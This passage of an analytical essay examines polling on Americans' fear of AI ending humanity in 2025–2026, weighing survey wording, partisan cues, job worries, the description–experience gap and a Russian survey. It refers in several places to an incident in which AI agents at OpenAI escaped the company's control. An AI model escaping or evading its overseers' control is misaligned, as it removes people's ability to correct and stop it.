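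Gallup's series shows little change between 2023 and 2026 but a sharp turn against AI between 2025 and 2026, so the choice of baseline matters a good deal.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults and no one else's views changed, the increase among liberals would raise the national figure by around five points.

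This is the best available evidence that fear of extinction has grown, but it doesn't show when. In early 2026, YouGov had asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. If people answered consistently, concern about AI would have been no higher than 41% then, since AI is a technology, and could have risen over the summer. But research on unpacking shows that people don't reliably answer this way, and some respondents may have been thinking of bombs or phones.

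#### Was there already a majority in 2025?

SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. If those figures are right, most Americans already thought nine months before the hack that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, which makes Politico's 63% much less surprising.

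The blog is a secondary source, and its account needs checking against YouGov's own tables. It is plausible, since 44% had already called AI a likely cause of extinction in YouGov's poll of spring 2023. But in Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June 2026, only 27% called extinction by AI likely. A real fall from the blog's 53% to 27% in eight months would be extraordinary when other measures showed growing pessimism. The difference more likely arises because Jain's poll asked voters instead of all adults, and asked about "extinction" instead of AI destroying humanity. The 26-point gap between two polls that seem to ask the same thing is much larger than any change over the summer.

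SmarterArticles also writes that "the belief rose on cue" after the September warnings, citing Politico's poll. But it gives no earlier result for Politico's question, which has different answer options from the question asked in October 2025. A person who thinks there is a moderate risk of something doesn't necessarily think it is likely.

#### Believing it and ranking it

Jain's poll also found that, just before the summer, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25% thought extinction by AI likely but did not name it, and about 2% did both. So roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else, though rounding makes these fractions approximate.

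The blog attributes this to people agreeing with the idea without holding it as a conviction. As evidence, it cites a London march in February 2026, which drew about 300 people and was the largest AI safety protest yet, and the absence of AI from the 16 worries that Gallup asked Americans to rate in March. The march is reasonable evidence of low commitment, but the Gallup list is not, because Gallup chose the items and even respondents who were very worried about AI had no way to say so.

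A voter may also name healthcare because she thinks Congress can do something about it. It is unknown whether the incidents changed any of this, because finding out would require asking the same question about top issues again after September.

### Odds on paper and odds from experience

Psychologists have a reason to expect incidents to affect people differently from warnings, known as the *description–experience gap*. People who read the odds of a rare event, such as a side effect in a drug leaflet, tend to choose as though it were more likely than it is, while people who learn from their own experience of taking the drug tend to choose as though it were less likely than it is.

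In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev showed that people can give a rare loss less weight when they learn about it from experience than when they read the odds. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. One group read these numbers. Another group saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see the outcomes before making a single choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Only 28% of those who pressed the buttons did, and the rest took the gamble, although it loses slightly more on average (3.2 points).

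Much of this difference comes from small samples. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, so perhaps seven times for the gamble. The chance of seven presses without a loss is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so about half of the students would never have seen the gamble lose. A student who saw one loss in seven presses saw a loss rate of 14% instead of the true 10%, and might reasonably have thought the gamble worse than it was.

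By the summer of 2026, 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Rutgers University's report on a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Hardly any of them will have seen AI do anything worse than make a mistake. If such experience reassures people, heavy users should be less worried about AI than light users.

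People who use AI often are slightly less worried about it than others. In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Gazzetta rightly adds that this doesn't prove that use reduces fear. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of the whole sample. Americans as a whole also grew more negative about AI as they took it up, so if use reassured them, something else outweighed that effect.

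#### What an incident adds

Nearly everyone also learned about the OpenAI hack by reading a description of it, since only a few people at the two companies lived through it. Unlike the leaflet in the laboratory, the news reports gave no odds. Readers learned that AI agents had escaped once and had to guess how often that would happen and how badly it might end.

Those two guesses can move in opposite directions, so an incident can leave a person either more worried or less. Suppose that in June a man thought there was a 2% chance each year that AI agents would escape a company's control, and that half of all escapes would end in catastrophe, which made the yearly risk of catastrophe 1%. After the hack, he raises the yearly chance of an escape to 50%. But he has now heard of an escape that embarrassed a company and killed no one, so he lowers the share that end in catastrophe. If he lowers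 it to 5%, his yearly risk rises to 2.5%. If he lowers it to 1%, his yearly risk falls to 0.5%.

Which of these is more sensible depends on why nobody died. The incident is an encouraging sign about human control if OpenAI's engineers could have stopped the agents at any time, but it is very little evidence of control if the agents simply had no reason to do anything worse. Most readers can't tell which is true, and Slovic thought people treat a small accident in a system that outsiders don't understand as a signal of worse to come.

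The incident could also change people's minds without changing either guess. A reader who had dismissed runaway AI as the plot of *The Terminator* might stop finding it silly and answer a pollster's question seriously for the first time, and her answer could go either way.

The polls can't separate these effects because they record only the combined result. An average like Quinnipiac's would also stay flat if the hack frightened some people and reassured about as many others. A panel survey, which asks the same people again, could show whether this happened.

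### Rival explanations

Even where opinion did change, the change may have a cause other than the incidents, most obviously fears about jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, people also came to expect more harm from AI in their daily lives. In Gallup's polls, the share expecting job losses rose from 73% to 79%. CBS News found that pessimism about AI in September was more closely associated with fears about jobs than with party or age.

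Fear for jobs could plausibly affect answers about extinction too, by adding to the general worry about AI that makes people rate all its dangers higher. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that people's everyday worry was more strongly related to whether they expected more harm than good from AI than to whether they expected extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its October poll, said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He then brought up *The Terminator*. If a pollster asked him about human survival, worry about self-driving trucks might influence his answer more than anything OpenAI's agents did.

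In September, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% said the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Distrust can raise or lower the risk people perceive. Someone who thinks AI executives are liars may conclude that they can't be trusted with a dangerous technology, or that their warnings are a sales pitch. In Politico's poll, 26% said such warnings were marketing, while about half thought the executives meant what they said.

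Changes in trust also poorly match the timing of changes in concern. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Trust was lowest in those two earlier years, yet concern about AI ending the human race was falling then.

News coverage is harder to treat as a rival explanation, since the public learned about the incidents from the news. Still, the amount of coverage may have mattered more than the incidents themselves. By 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development, an argument few people had sought out before. If September's coverage worked like the doom headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, it may have raised people's ratings a little for a few weeks without changing their longer-term beliefs. Most of these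 polls took place within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, when any such effect would have been near its peak.

#### Whose president says it won't happen

Party cues are the most plausible explanation for the one clear change in fear of extinction. YouGov found that concern rose 19 points among liberals but did not rise among conservatives, and something that frightened everybody should have raised it in both groups. People who know too little to judge an issue themselves often adopt the opinions of politicians they trust, and Trump was telling his supporters that there was nothing to fear.

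Trump's statement in September that he had no concerns came too late to have started the partisan split. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers researchers they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, before his statement, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The shift was not visible in overall confidence, which had barely changed at 46%. A likelier cause is the change of government in January 2025, after which Democrats may have come to see AI companies as allies of a president they opposed.

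Democrats have other reasons for turning against AI. The share of Democrats who were extremely or very concerned about its effect on the environment grew from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026, according to an Associated Press poll reported in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams. A liberal who is angry about a data centre's water use may give a gloomier answer to every question about AI.

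The gap between the parties depends on the question. In late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was much smaller when Politico asked about the destruction of humanity. About 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 17% of each group called it almost certain, according to *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) in the conservative outlet The Blaze.

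Most Trump voters did not follow him in dismissing the danger. He dismissed it on 11 September, and in a Politico poll taken two to four days later, three in five of them rated it at least moderate. They may have been listening to Musk, who had taken Amodei's side. The figure might also have been higher, perhaps 70%, if Trump had said nothing. The clearest remaining difference between the parties' voters was over pausing AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured.

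### Beyond the United States

A country where people heard about the same incidents but not from the same politicians would be a useful comparison, but no one asked people in such a country the same question before and after the incidents. In British polls, the share of people naming AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 7% to 17%, but those polls ended in 2023.

Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,800 adults in Russia, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026. In the survey, 18% thought fears of AI escaping human control were definitely justified and 41% thought them rather justified, a total of 59%, although the newspaper says "more than 60%". Another 31% called the fears exaggerated. Concern about losing control is evidently not confined to Americans, but a single survey can't show whether the summer's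 incidents increased it.

Among Russians, 49% of those under 30 thought the fears were justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. In the United States, young people are more pessimistic than their elders. AP-NORC found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The questions differ, so the age patterns in the two countries may not really be different. If they are, that would fit the idea that young Americans' unease is largely about work, since Gallup also found that the share of young Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen by 13 points in a year.
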